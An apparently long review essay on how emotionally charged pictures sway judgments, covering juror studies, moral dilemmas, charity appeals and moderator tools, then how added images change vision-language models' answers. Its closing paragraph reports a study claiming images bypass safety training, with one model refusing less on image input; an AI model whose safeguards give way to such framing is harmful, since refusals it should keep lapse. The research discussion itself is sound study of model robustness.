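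In the second experiment, about 40 people judged similar dilemmas while keeping track of a series of shapes, a series of shape names, or nothing. Keeping track of shapes, which should make it harder to picture anything else, made people more accepting of the sacrifice. Keeping track of names made no detectable difference. The typical rating on a seven-point scale rose from about 2.9 with no extra task to about 3.5 with the shapes, assuming the researchers used base-10 logarithms to transform the ratings.

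In the third experiment, researchers asked 370 people what they had pictured. Readers of the footbridge dilemma pictured the one man more vividly than the five people on the track, while readers of the trolley dilemma pictured both about equally. People who pictured the one person more vividly disapproved more of the sacrifice, but the correlation was only 0.18, and vividness explained only part of the difference in disapproval between the dilemmas.

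These experiments are indirect evidence about pictures, because nobody in them saw a photograph. They also don't show that emotion was responsible for the results. Amit and Greene point out that images have to be specific in a way that words don't. Anyone who pictures the footbridge has to picture a push, but saving five lives is easier to think about in the abstract. Imagery may therefore give more weight to whatever is easiest to picture.

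Philosophers disagree about whether to push the man, so we can't call the effect of imagery an excess shift. Someone who pictures only him neglects the five other people, but someone who compares the numbers without picturing anyone may not grasp what killing him would be like.

### Disgusting pictures and moral conviction

A picture can also make people more certain that an issue is a moral one. Wisneski and Skitka (2017), in *Moralization Through Moral Shock*, measured moral conviction about abortion, meaning the extent to which people see their view as a matter of right and wrong rather than preference. Participants had to say whether a picture or a word had appeared on a screen. Depending on the group, the pictures showed aborted fetuses, animal abuse, other disgusting things or neutral subjects. They appeared for either 250 milliseconds or 14, which is too short for people to notice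 what they are seeing.

The pictures of fetuses strengthened moral conviction, but only when people could consciously see them. Other disgusting pictures did not have this effect. In the second study, disgust statistically accounted for the increase, while anger and beliefs about harm did not. Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt conclude in *Attitude moralization* that the process is probably neither intuitive nor based on perceptions of harm.

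A later study, *The roles of disgust and harm perception in political attitude moralization* (Wisneski, Hanson and Morgan, 2020), complicates this account. The researchers tried to disgust people but made them angry instead, and this had no effect on moral conviction. The experiment therefore did not fairly test the effect of disgust. However, people who perceived more harm became more morally convinced over time, whereas disgust, anger and sadness did not predict such a change. It is still unclear whether the feeling or the perceived harm matters more.

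Even if the 2017 result is right, it doesn't show whether the pictures informed anyone. An opponent of abortion might say the pictures show what the procedure does to a human being. A supporter might reply that pictures of heart surgery are disgusting too, and that a fetus's appearance can't settle its moral status. The two sides disagree about what the pictures are evidence of, so they will also disagree about how much the pictures should change anyone's mind.

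### One victim with a name and a face

Charities often show donors a single child, because people supposedly give more to a particular person than to an anonymous one. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. In 2005, Kogut and Ritov asked Israeli students to help pay for a drug that would save either one sick child or eight. Showing students the children's names, ages and pictures increased contributions for the single child but not for the eight.

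The effect now looks doubtful. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 studies and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping, which accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in how much people helped. The effect was most reliable for appeals with features such as a photograph of a single poor child. When Maier and colleagues later adjusted the same studies for publication bias, the correlation fell to 0.002. They also repeated a well-known 2007 experiment and found no effect, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications.

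Other researchers repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with 1,835 Americans, who imagined they had earned $5 and could donate some of it. Neither naming and picturing the children nor changing the number of children made a difference to donations. The average donation was about $3, and many participants gave the full $5, which may have hidden a small effect. But the original experiment had fewer than 130 participants, so its result could easily have been a fluke.

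These experiments usually add a name and other details to the photograph, so even if the effect were real, it would not show what the photograph alone does. It is therefore poor support for the popular idea that a face reliably makes people care.

### When suffering counts against the victim

A vivid picture of suffering can even turn people against the person who suffers. In a 1966 experiment, participants watched what they thought was live video of a woman receiving painful electric shocks, but she was acting. Those who expected the shocks to continue rated her character less favourably than those who thought they were over. According to just-world theory, people want to believe that everyone gets what they deserve, so if they can't stop an injustice, they can make it seem less unjust by judging the victim's character more harshly.

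Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2020), in *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, combined 55 experiments on this reaction, with 5,947 participants. On average, people thought slightly worse of an innocent victim when the injustice was greater, by 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers also had 60 people rank different ways of learning about suffering by how upsetting they would be, and used the rankings to score each experiment. The effect was larger in experiments with more upsetting presentations:

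| How people learn of the suffering | Emotional impact score | Predicted effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Written account by someone else | 3.73 | 0.04 |
| Photographs | 5.48 | 0.27 |
| Live camera | 7.28 | 0.50 |

The figures in the last column come from the line that Dawtry and colleagues fitted to all the experiments. The figure for photographs is uncertain because only one of the 55 experiments used still images. The more upsetting experiments also tended to be older, so the pattern might reflect a change in how people treat victims since the 1960s. And if researchers were more likely to publish results in which people derogated the victim, the average effect could be close to zero.

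Dawtry and colleagues ran two new experiments to separate emotional impact from age. In one, people either watched security footage of a robbery or read a description with the same content. Those who watched the footage rated the victim worse when comparing the victim with other people, but not on an absolute scale. The researchers suggest that people avoid openly disparaging a victim but will do so through a comparison that seems reasonable.

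Being robbed is no evidence of bad character, so any drop in the ratings is unjustified. The result also shows why a lawyer can't assume that a more upsetting picture will bring more sympathy.

### The argument that feeling can inform

Despite these errors, there is a good argument that a picture's emotional force can be legitimate:

1. Words can leave a person with too mild an idea of some harms.
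2. An emotional response to a picture can help the person grasp how severe the harm was.
3. Some decisions depend on how severe the harm was.

If all three premises are true, an emotional response to a picture can sometimes improve a decision. It doesn't follow that a stronger response is always better, or that every decision benefits.

The response to photographs of Emmett Till's body supports the first premise. In August 1955, white men in Mississippi abducted and killed Till, a 14-year-old Black boy from Chicago. His mother, Mamie Till-Mobley, insisted on an open coffin, and *Jet* magazine published photographs of his mutilated face. Many Americans already knew that lynchings happened, but for some of them the photographs changed what that knowledge meant. People who later joined the civil rights movement remembered the pictures as a turning point. We can't separate the effect of the photographs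 from that of the murder, the trial and his mother's campaigning, but we doubt that a written list of injuries would have had the same effect.

The 2015 photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian boy who drowned while his family was trying to reach Greece, is a weaker example. Arithmetic of Compassion's *One Picture Broke the Heart of the World* (2016) shows that Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" surged that September. Searches measure attention, though, and people can pay attention to a crisis without understanding it better.

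For the second premise, Bandes and Salerno cite research on how emotion contributes to ordinary decisions. Fear of a snake carries information about danger, and outrage can be a way of appraising what someone has done. They also describe patients whose brain injuries had impaired their emotions but not their other mental faculties. These patients made decisions that harmed themselves or other people, or could not decide at all. One of them, known as Elliot, could imagine many possible outcomes but had no feelings about them.

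The research on brain injuries is strong evidence against the idea that the best juror would feel nothing, but weaker evidence for showing jurors a gruesome photograph. A healthy person who hears a medical examiner describe a murder already has feelings about it, and the research does not show that stronger feelings would help her judge the harm more accurately.

The third premise is clearly true of some decisions, such as those about damages and death sentences. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed murder victims' relatives to describe their loss to the jury at capital sentencing hearings. The judge in the trial of Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, wanted to limit such testimony to "facts, rather than the emotional impact", but a mother's grief over losing her daughter is one of the facts.

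Bandes and Salerno conclude that courts should stop treating emotion as the mark of prejudice. They want judges to ask what the evidence is supposed to convey, how emotion affects its ability to do so, and whether that effect helps or hinders the purpose of the hearing. Their example of a video about a murder victim's life, with music by Enya, shows why these questions are better than asking how upset the jurors will be. The California Supreme Court allowed the video partly because it contained no outrage. The music could make jurors sad about almost anyone, so the sadness it adds is not information about this victim. A photograph that arouses much more emotion might be more informative if jurors are responding to what happened to her.

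### What disgust and sympathy respond to

The argument depends on people's feelings matching the severity of the harm, and disgust often doesn't match it. A shallow cut to the scalp can cover a face in blood, while a fatal poisoning may leave no visible mark. The pathologist may even have caused some of the most disgusting features of an autopsy photograph, as with the opened skull in *Bocharski*.

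The philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the legal scholar Dan Kahan disagree about whether disgust belongs in legal judgment. Nussbaum argues that disgust is at root a fear of contamination and of our own animal bodies, and that people have often directed it at groups they despise, such as Jews and gay men. She considers anger a better guide because it is about a wrong someone has done. Kahan replies that disgust is also how people recognise and condemn cruelty. He thinks a society that renounced disgust would lose an important way of expressing that some acts are vile, and would still be influenced by it without admitting it.

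Kahan's defence is more convincing for disgust at an act than for disgust at a body. It makes sense to be disgusted that a man tortured somebody for fun, but this disgust depends on knowing what he did and why. A photograph of the corpse can arouse disgust before the viewer knows either, and the same wounds would look just as bad if a machine had caused them. The feeling is informative about cruelty only when other evidence connects the wounds to a cruel act.

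Sympathy has a different weakness, which is that people do not give it equally. In the American replication of the charity experiment, participants who were told that the pictured children were Russian offered less money than those who were told they were American, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, although the pictures were the same. Phalen and colleagues found some signs that White mock jurors respond differently to photographs of victims depending on the victim's race.

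Sympathy also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people who need it. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis with 13,259 participants, found that people tend to help less when the group of victims is larger. The American replication found no drop, but its participants offered about as much for one child as for eight. If their feelings had been a good measure of severity, eight dying children should have moved them more than one.

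Bandes and Salerno describe similar problems with testimony about victims. In one study, mock jurors judged a murder more serious when the victim was respectable. Interviews with former capital jurors suggested that a victim's loving family mattered less to them when the victim was not white. Keeping photographs out of court would not solve this, because words also convey race and class. A photograph might even reduce selectivity by making it harder to ignore a victim people would rather not think about, which was part of what Till's mother hoped for.

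Till's case also illustrates the most important objection, which is that the severity of an injury does not identify who caused it. An all-white jury acquitted the two men tried for his murder, who later admitted to a magazine that they had killed him. The verdict was a terrible injustice, but the photographs of his face could not have shown who was responsible. The case against the men depended on other evidence, including testimony that they had taken him from his great-uncle's house.

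Feelings that are appropriate when judging severity can easily affect judgments of responsibility too. Bandes and Salerno cite an experiment in which some mock jurors heard testimony about how a murder had affected the victim's family. Those jurors rated the prosecution's case for guilt as stronger than did jurors who had not heard the testimony, although the family's grief was not evidence of who committed the murder.

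### One photograph, two questions

Suppose someone has stabbed a woman, Nora, to death in her kitchen. The prosecution accuses her brother-in-law, and the defence blames a burglar. A photograph shows deep cuts across her palms, which suggest that she was conscious and tried to grab the knife. If the jury convicts him, it will also have to decide, as the jury in *Spears* did, whether she consciously suffered.

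These cuts are equally likely whether the burglar or her brother-in-law killed Nora, so the likelihood ratio on who did it is 1. Suppose that such cuts occur in 60% of stabbings in which the victim is conscious and in 5% of those in which the first blow knocks the victim out. The likelihood ratio on whether she was conscious is then 0.6 divided by 0.05, or 12.

A juror starts out undecided on both questions. The photograph horrifies him, and he moves to 65% on each:

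| | Before | Justified by the photograph | Juror's actual belief | Excess shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brother-in-law did it | 50% | 50% | 65% | 1.86 |
| Nora was conscious | 50% | 92% | 65% | 0.15 |

The juror has reacted too strongly to the photograph in deciding who killed Nora, and not strongly enough in deciding whether she was conscious. A judge who applied Rule 403 by asking only whether the photograph was upsetting would miss this difference.

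The two questions sometimes overlap. A prosecutor might argue that thirty wounds suggest a personal hatred that a burglar would be unlikely to have. If so, the savagery of the attack would be some evidence about who the killer was, with a likelihood ratio greater than 1. But the inference depends on the number of wounds, which a medical examiner can state in a sentence, and not on how horrible they look.

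If the examiner has already explained the cuts to the jury, the photograph may add nothing to the evidence that Nora was conscious. It might still give the jurors a better sense of how terrible her death was. A likelihood ratio can't measure this, because the jurors are now deciding how much her death matters, not what happened.

Researchers could still test whether photographs improve such judgments by checking whether people who see them are better at telling worse harms from lesser ones. Suppose one victim died within seconds and another after twenty minutes of pain, and people who read descriptions rate the suffering at 7 and 8 out of 10. If photographs change the ratings to 4 and 9, they have probably helped people grasp the difference. If the ratings become 9 and 9, the photographs have only made both deaths seem worse. And if the quick death left more blood, people who see the photographs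 might rate its victim as having suffered more.

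## What reduces the effect on human decision-makers

A good remedy for a prejudicial picture would remove the excess shift in judgment and keep whatever the picture properly proves. Courts mostly attempt this by telling jurors how to use the evidence, which is easy but unreliable. Keeping the picture from the person who decides is more reliable, but it also removes any useful information in the picture. Researchers have tested few remedies with gruesome photographs, and several of their tests used evidence that didn't influence verdicts even without a remedy.

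### Telling jurors to ignore it

American judges give jurors two kinds of instruction about evidence. An instruction to disregard requires jurors to ignore inadmissible evidence they have already seen or heard (Sklansky, 2013). A limiting instruction allows them to use evidence for one purpose but not another. In Nora's case, a judge might tell jurors to use the photograph of her palms to decide whether she was conscious, but not to decide who stabbed her. That seems harder to obey than an instruction to disregard, since jurors have to study the photograph closely for the first question and then ignore it for the second.

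Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and an instruction to ignore it did not reliably remove the effect. In two experiments by Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009), mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence when it was neutral but not when it was unusual. A gruesome photograph is probably closer to the unusual kind. Still, Sklansky thinks that lawyers exaggerate the failure and that instructions probably work, though imperfectly and better in some circumstances than in others.

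*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes two popular explanations for jurors' failure to disregard such evidence. One is that trying to suppress a thought can make it more prominent, especially when the mind is busy with something else, such as following a trial. The other, called reactance, is that people resist restrictions on their freedom, so a stern warning may make the forbidden evidence more attractive. In a University of Chicago project in the 1950s, mock jurors awarded more money when a judge told them to disregard the defendant's insurance than when they heard about it without objection.

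Jurors may also ignore evidence more readily when they can see why it is worthless. In a 1997 experiment by Kassin and Sommers, fewer participants voted to convict when the judge excluded a wiretap because it was unreliable than when he excluded it because it had been obtained illegally. A judge can't call a genuine autopsy photograph unreliable, but could explain that the wounds would look the same whoever had caused them.

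McCowan (2022), in *Moral Foundations and Prejudicial Evidence*, tested another kind of explanation. The standard instruction said that the law did not allow the evidence, and told participants to decide as if they had never heard it. The new one added that people who violate our moral values can trigger automatic judgments without a rational basis, and asked participants to resist them. In a sexual assault case, the prejudicial evidence was the complainant's past relationship with a friend of the defendant. In an assault case, it was the defendant's membership of a police group that encouraged violence against protesters. These were the percentages of guilty verdicts:

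| | No prejudicial evidence | Evidence, no objection | Standard instruction | New instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual assault (544 people) | 45.8% | 41.9% | 42.1% | 43.6% |
| Assault (509 people) | 34.6% | 35.8% | 37.3% | 39.1% |

None of the differences was significant. The evidence did not change verdicts even when nobody objected to it, so the instructions had no effect to remove. The only hint of prejudice was in the assault case, where participants who placed less value on authority blamed the defendant more after reading about the police group. Neither instruction prevented this, but the pattern was small and appeared in only one of seven measures.

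McCowan also found that participants thought the prejudicial evidence would influence the average person much more than it had influenced them. In the sexual assault case, they rated its influence on others at 6.2 out of 9 and on themselves at 3.7. People who believe they are immune to such evidence have little reason to correct for it. In this experiment, though, participants may have judged its influence on themselves accurately and overestimated its influence on others.

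Sandberg and colleagues tried four additions to the usual instruction. Mock jurors promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence and advised future jurors on how to do it. The judge then explained why the evidence, an old conviction, was not very relevant, and the defence lawyer questioned the prosecutor's motives for mentioning it. In the first experiment, only the combination of all four had a significant effect. The researchers tested 15 effects, so even if none were real, they had a better than even chance of finding at least one significant result by luck.

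Their second experiment, with 624 people, tested the full package again. The conviction rate was 37.2% with the package and 46.5% with the instruction alone, but the difference was significant only by a one-sided test. A bigger problem is that the old conviction had hardly any effect to remove. Of the people who didn't hear about it, 43.5% convicted, compared with 44.7% of those who heard about it when nobody objected. If the package did lower convictions, it must have done so by making people more favourable to the defence in general.

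An experiment that did use photographs has the same problem. Cush and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *The Influence of Limiting Instructions on Processing and Judgments*, gave 108 mock jurors a murder case with gruesome or neutral photographs. Those given a limiting instruction early convicted less often than those given it late or not at all. But the gruesome photographs did not raise convictions, so the early instruction may simply have made people more cautious. An instruction that works as intended would lower convictions only among people who see gruesome photographs.

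### Showing fewer photographs, for less time

A judge could instead limit how much of the gruesome evidence jurors see. Bean tested this with a 27-minute video of a trial in which a man was accused of cutting his wife's throat and the defence argued that she had killed herself. All participants heard a pathologist describe the wound. The first experiment had 446 participants and varied when and for how long they saw one autopsy photograph. The second had 613 participants and compared one photograph with four, shown for the same total time.

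| Photographs | Disgust (1 to 5) | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| None | 2.76 | 48.2% |
| One, for 30 seconds, including the opening statement | 3.13 | 45.8% |
| One, for 30 seconds, including the closing statement | 3.02 | 51.9% |
| One, for about 6 minutes | 3.54 | 50.0% |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| None | 2.70 | 44.4% |
| One, for about 3 minutes | 3.22 | 53.5% |
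| Four, for about 3 minutes in total | 3.36 | 57.7% |

In the first experiment, six minutes of exposure made people more disgusted than a late 30-second exposure or none. People in the six-minute group also recommended longer sentences than people who saw no photograph, although the second experiment found no effect on sentences. Verdicts did not differ significantly. The six-minute exposure included an extra showing, so it is unclear whether total time or repetition caused the additional disgust.

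Showing people the photograph early rather than late made no significant difference. This is weak evidence about timing, because both groups also saw it in the middle of the trial, during the pathologist's testimony.

Bean concludes that courts should limit the number of gruesome photographs, because four of them significantly raised convictions and one did not. But one photograph raised the conviction rate by about 9 points, which narrowly missed significance, and the other three added only about 4 points (95% confidence interval: about −5 to +14). A judge who cuts four photographs to one may therefore leave most of the effect in place.

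People showed no sign of getting used to the photographs, as viewers of violent films sometimes do. But prosecutors in real trials can show many more than four, and jurors might eventually become less sensitive to them.

### Changing or replacing the picture

Printing photographs in black and white clearly reduced their effect in only the first of the two murder experiments that CONCEPT summarises, and it made no significant difference with the photograph of a severed leg. It can also remove information, for example by making a bruise look like a shadow.

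A judge could crop a photo to keep the wound but remove the victim's face, which Salerno and Phalen suspect has more impact than a limb. Researchers do not seem to have tested cropping by itself. It would be a mistake to crop out anything that shows the wound's location or size.

A diagram or 3D model can leave out blood and damaged skin. In *The effect of different imaging techniques for the visualisation of evidence* (2019), Errickson, Fawcett and colleagues played a mock trial to 91 people, who had to decide whether a man with a fractured skull had fallen or the defendant had pushed him. An expert illustrated the fracture with photographs, a digital 3D model or a 3D-printed skull.

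| | Said they understood the technical language | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 79% | 25% |
| Digital model | 88% | 24% |
| Printed skull | 94% | 45% |

Errickson and colleagues recommend 3D imaging because they say it improves understanding, but the differences they found were not significant, and they asked participants whether they had understood instead of testing them. The apparent rise in guilty verdicts with the printed skull was not significant either, but it is a reason not to assume that a clean model is harmless. Most participants who voted guilty cited the force needed to break the skull, although nobody had mentioned that force in the trial.

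The experiment can't show whether models reduce the effect of gore, because even the photographs showed only bare bone from an archaeological dig. In *3D printed skulls in court*, Henningsen, Thorlacius-Ussing and colleagues (2023) asked 29 Danish judges, lawyers and forensic pathologists about a printed skull. Some compared it to a toy, but others found it confronting. One prosecutor said the print didn't bother him, but he would have closed a folder of autopsy photographs.

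Several interviewees thought a smaller or less realistic print would be easier to look at. But a printed skull can't show injuries to soft tissue. One prosecutor insisted on showing a photograph of probes in a deep wound because the depth was the main evidence that the attacker had meant to kill. A side-view diagram with measurements might prove the same thing, and comparing the two would be a useful experiment.

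The parties can also replace a picture with an agreed written statement, much as the defendant in *Old Chief* offered to do with his criminal record. In Nora's case, it might say that she had deep cuts across both palms and that a conscious person could have got them by grabbing the knife. Jurors would not see the wounds, but knowing about them could still prejudice them. Bean's second experiment gives a rough idea of the benefit. Participants who only heard a witness describe the wound were less disgusted than those who saw photographs, and convicted less often than those who saw four. A dry written statement might have even less effect than the witness's description.

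An agreed statement is best when the picture would only repeat what both sides accept, but it is a poor substitute when jurors need to judge something words don't convey, such as how badly a scar disfigures someone.

### Changing who sees it, and when

In a jury trial, the judge can exclude a photograph before jurors see it. This removes its whole effect without relying on jurors to ignore it, but judges admit most photographs.

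A judge sitting without a jury decides both which evidence to admit and what the facts are. In experiments by Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), cited by McCowan, judges could not always ignore evidence they had excluded. Those who learned of an alleged rape victim's sexual history and ruled it inadmissible were still less likely to convict than judges who had not heard about it. Judges were better at ignoring some other information, such as what a police search had found when they had to decide whether the search was justified.

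None of this research involved gruesome photographs, so we don't know how well a judge could ignore one. Courts have little reason to rely on that ability when another judge could rule on the photographs first. A court without a second judge available could have a clerk describe each photograph, and the judge would look only if the description left the photograph's relevance in doubt.

Deliberation might help if jurors remind one another of the rules. London and Nunez (2000) reported that inadmissible evidence biased mock jurors less after they deliberated than before. Researchers could test whether the same is true of photographs by using the design of *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts* (Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan, 1981), which collected verdicts from 288 mock jurors individually and then from their groups. Deliberation may do less to reduce the effect of photographs. Discussion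 is good at correcting a mistake that only some jurors have made, but a gruesome photograph pushes all of them in the same direction, and they may take their agreement as a sign that they are right.

Forensic laboratories have a different solution, called linear sequential unmasking, which the psychologist Itiel Dror and others proposed in 2015. A fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and writes down its features before she sees the suspect's print. She can revise her notes afterwards, but she has to record the change. If she saw the suspect's print first, she might find features in a smudged crime-scene print because she had already seen them in the suspect's. McCowan cites a survey in which about a third of the forensic examiners who considered bias a problem in their field thought it did not affect their own judgments. It therefore makes sense to use a procedure that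 doesn't depend on examiners noticing their own bias.

Courts can apply the same idea by splitting a trial. In the guardrail case, jurors could first decide whether the company was liable, and see the photograph of the severed leg only when they had to set damages. This would prevent the photograph from affecting their decision on liability. Splitting the trial wouldn't work if the photograph were also evidence about the guardrail, and it can take longer.

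Recording an early judgment helps less if the decision-maker can still change it, as some participants in Jaeger and colleagues' experiment did after seeing the parties' faces. Even so, the record makes the influence visible. If a judge writes down a 40% probability of guilt before seeing a photograph and 60% afterwards, she can ask what fact in the photograph justified the increase.

### Blurring and greyscale for moderators

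Content moderators usually have to look at the picture because it is part of what they are judging. They may see hundreds of disturbing images, so researchers have mainly looked for ways to protect their wellbeing. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tested greyscale and blurring with people doing real review work. Greyscale reduced the emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with.

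Moderators can avoid some of that difficulty if they control the blur. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020), people could reveal parts of a blurred image when they needed to. This reduced the emotional impact without making them slower or less accurate.

That is good evidence for using interactive blurring to protect moderators, but a moderator can feel better without becoming less prejudiced. Overall accuracy could stay the same if blurring prevented some mistakes caused by emotion but hid details that moderators needed in other cases. Researchers could test for prejudice by using posts like the one with the injured protester and the sober caption, and checking whether moderators who see the photograph blurred or in greyscale are less likely to label the post a threat.

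## What an added picture does to a vision-language model's judgments

An irrelevant picture can change a VLM's answer even when the prompt includes an instruction to ignore it, as in the idiom experiment by Omar and colleagues. The changes in that experiment mostly did not follow what the pictures showed, so they differ from the effect of a gruesome photograph on a juror. Some models have the opposite fault and make little use of pictures they need.

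### How a picture enters the calculation

A typical VLM has two main parts. A vision encoder, which is a neural network, turns the picture into a sequence of visual tokens, each a long list of numbers. A language model turns the words of the prompt into tokens too, processes both kinds together and writes the answer one token at a time. All six open-weight models tested in *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) work this way. In some other models, such as LLaMA-3.2-90B, an adapter between the two parts lets the language model draw on the encoder's output.

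The language model combines tokens through a calculation called attention. It gives each token a score for how relevant it is at that point, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose a prompt has 200 text tokens that each score 3, and a picture adds 1,000 visual tokens that each score 0. The picture then gets about 20% of the total weight. An instruction to ignore the picture just adds more text tokens. If the model has been trained to respond to such an instruction by lowering the visual tokens' scores to −4, the picture's share falls to about 0.5%. The share can't reach zero, because e raised to any power is positive. A real model repeats this calculation many times with different scores, so the picture has many chances to affect the result.

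A small influence can change a model's answer when two options are nearly tied. If "guilty" leads "not guilty" by 0.02 in the model's final scores, a shift of 0.03 toward "not guilty" reverses the verdict. So a model can follow the instruction fairly well and still change its answer in close cases. The only sure way to prevent a picture from affecting the answer is to leave it out of the input.

### Pictures that the model should ignore

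The idiom experiment, which Omar and colleagues call the Misleading-Image Stress Test, measured how often this happens. It uses 200 English sentences, each containing a phrase that can be literal or figurative. Half use the phrase figuratively, for example to say that John was ready to hit the sack after a long day. An aligned picture shows the phrase's meaning in the sentence, here someone going to bed, and a misleading picture shows the other meaning, such as someone punching a sack.

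Thirteen VLMs labelled every sentence on a four-step scale from fully figurative to fully literal. They did so with no picture, with the aligned picture and with the misleading one. The prompt said to decide from the sentence alone, so no picture should have changed any label. Omar and colleagues also measured how often labels changed when they kept the picture but deleted the paragraph telling the model to ignore it. These are the flip rates for four of the models and the average for all thirteen:

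| Model | Aligned picture added | Misleading picture added | Prompt edited, picture kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.9% | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.0% | 18.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.2% | 39.6% | 29.3% |
| All thirteen | 20.5% | 19.4% | 11.6% |

The last column matters because almost any edit to the input can change a model's answers. In every model, both kinds of picture changed more labels than the prompt edit did, but for GPT-5.2 the difference was only about two percentage points. The first two columns reflect two changes at once, because the prompt included the paragraph about ignoring the picture only when there was a picture. But Omar and colleagues found the same pattern when they added the picture without mentioning it in the prompt.

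If the models had adopted the meanings shown in the pictures, the misleading pictures should have shifted labels toward the wrong meaning. The aligned and misleading pictures led to different labels in 17.1% of comparisons, but only 37% of those differences went toward the meaning in the picture. Perhaps the instruction made some models overcorrect for the picture, as some mock jurors seem to do when they guard against their own reactions. Most of the label changes were also small. Among the seven models that agreed best with human annotators, 71% of the changes did not cross the line between figurative and literal.

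The pictures hardly affected overall accuracy. The models agreed with the majority of human annotators on 54.4% of labels without a picture, 53.7% with an aligned picture and 54.7% with a misleading one. But a picture can change many labels without changing accuracy, if it corrects as many as it makes wrong. Suppose a model labels 100 sentences and gets 54 right. A picture then changes 20 labels, of which 8 go from right to wrong, 8 from wrong to right, and 4 from one wrong label to another. The model still gets 54 right, so someone who checked only its accuracy would miss all 20 changes.

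The eight corrections are not reassuring, because an irrelevant picture caused them and another picture might undo them. If the labels were verdicts, eight people would have received the wrong one because of the picture.

These flip rates probably overstate the problem for easier decisions. The four labels are hard to tell apart, and all three human annotators agreed on only about 60% of the sentences, so many of the models' choices were probably close. No annotator labelled the same sentence twice, so we also don't know how often people would change their own labels. Omar and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Both pictures were related to the phrase, so the test can't show whether an unrelated picture would also change the models' labels.

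A blank picture may have less effect. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) added plain white images to exam questions as a control, and accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the text-only result. But the paper reports accuracy and not how often individual answers changed, so some changes may have cancelled out.

### Models that make little use of the picture

A model that ignored pictures would do perfectly on the stress test but would be useless for judging anything that depends on a picture. Some models come surprisingly close to ignoring pictures.

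Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had vision-language models choose the better of two answers to a question about a picture, first with the picture and then without it. On one set of questions, GPT-4o agreed with people's choices 66.5% of the time with the picture and 65.5% without it. On another set, its agreement fell from 61.1% to 57.9% without the picture. None of the six models gained more than about four points from having the picture.

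Zou and colleagues think the models were choosing the more informative answer without checking it against the picture. One question asked for the name of a park. The correct answer said the picture didn't show the name, while the wrong answer gave a name and claimed it was on a bench. A model chose the invented name, although it answered correctly when the researchers asked it the question directly. In the first set of questions, the more informative answer was right about two-thirds of the time, so preferring it could look like good judgment. When the more informative answer was wrong, accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower.

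*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which models that can describe a picture correctly still do not mark down a false claim about it. Recognising what is in a picture evidently does not ensure that a model will use it in its verdict.

Still, the small loss of accuracy in Zou and colleagues' experiment does not prove that the pictures had little influence. As the stress test showed, adding a picture can change many individual choices while accuracy stays almost the same. The poor results when the informative answer was wrong are better evidence that the models were not checking the pictures.

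To tell whether a model uses pictures well, researchers need to test it with pictures it should ignore and with pictures it should use. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, did both with 26 models that scored answers from 1 to 10. In one test, they added an unrelated picture to a text-only task, and the score should have stayed the same. In another, they replaced a picture that the task required with an unrelated one, and the score should have dropped. A perfect result in either column below is 1:

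| Model | Score stayed the same when it should | Score dropped when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.947 | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.961 | 0.296 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.925 | 0.959 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without reasoning | 0.814 | 0.973 |

GPT-5.1 had the steadiest scores of these when the picture was irrelevant, but its scores also changed least when the necessary picture was missing, so its steadiness may come partly from giving pictures little weight. Claude Opus 4.5 without reasoning lowered its scores sharply when the necessary picture was wrong, but its scores also changed when the picture was irrelevant. Its result of 0.814 means that if it originally gave an answer 8 out of 10, an unrelated picture would change that score by an average of 1.3 points. With reasoning, the change is about half a point.

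Reasoning made all three Claude models in the study steadier but made one of the Qwen models slightly less steady, so it doesn't reliably solve the problem. With reasoning, though, some models may flip less often in actual use than they did in the stress test.

### Moral dilemmas presented as images

Yang and colleagues tested six VLMs on moral choices, using 84,240 computer-generated versions of dilemmas such as the trolley problem. They presented the dilemmas in three ways. In text mode, the model received a typed description. In image mode, it received a cartoon-like picture of the scene with the description written inside it. In caption mode, the model first described the picture and copied out its text, then made its choice from what it had written. The researchers told the models to answer with only a yes or a no.

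One part of the study varied how many people an action would save and how many it would sacrifice. In text mode, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would save one person and sacrifice ten, and about 60% of the time when it would save ten and sacrifice one. In image mode, it acted between 30% and 35% of the time whatever the numbers were. Qwen3-VL-8B also became much less sensitive to the numbers in image mode, and its answers were nearly the same whether acting would save one life or five. For most models, results in caption mode were close to those in text mode.

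Gemini-2.5-flash was a partial exception. It remained about as sensitive to the numbers in image mode as in text mode, but it refused to answer less often when it received an image. For versions of the trolley problem, its refusal rate fell from 0.55% to 0.06%. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that pictures bypass safety training, but the model answered more than 99% of the time in both modes, so the practical difference was tiny.

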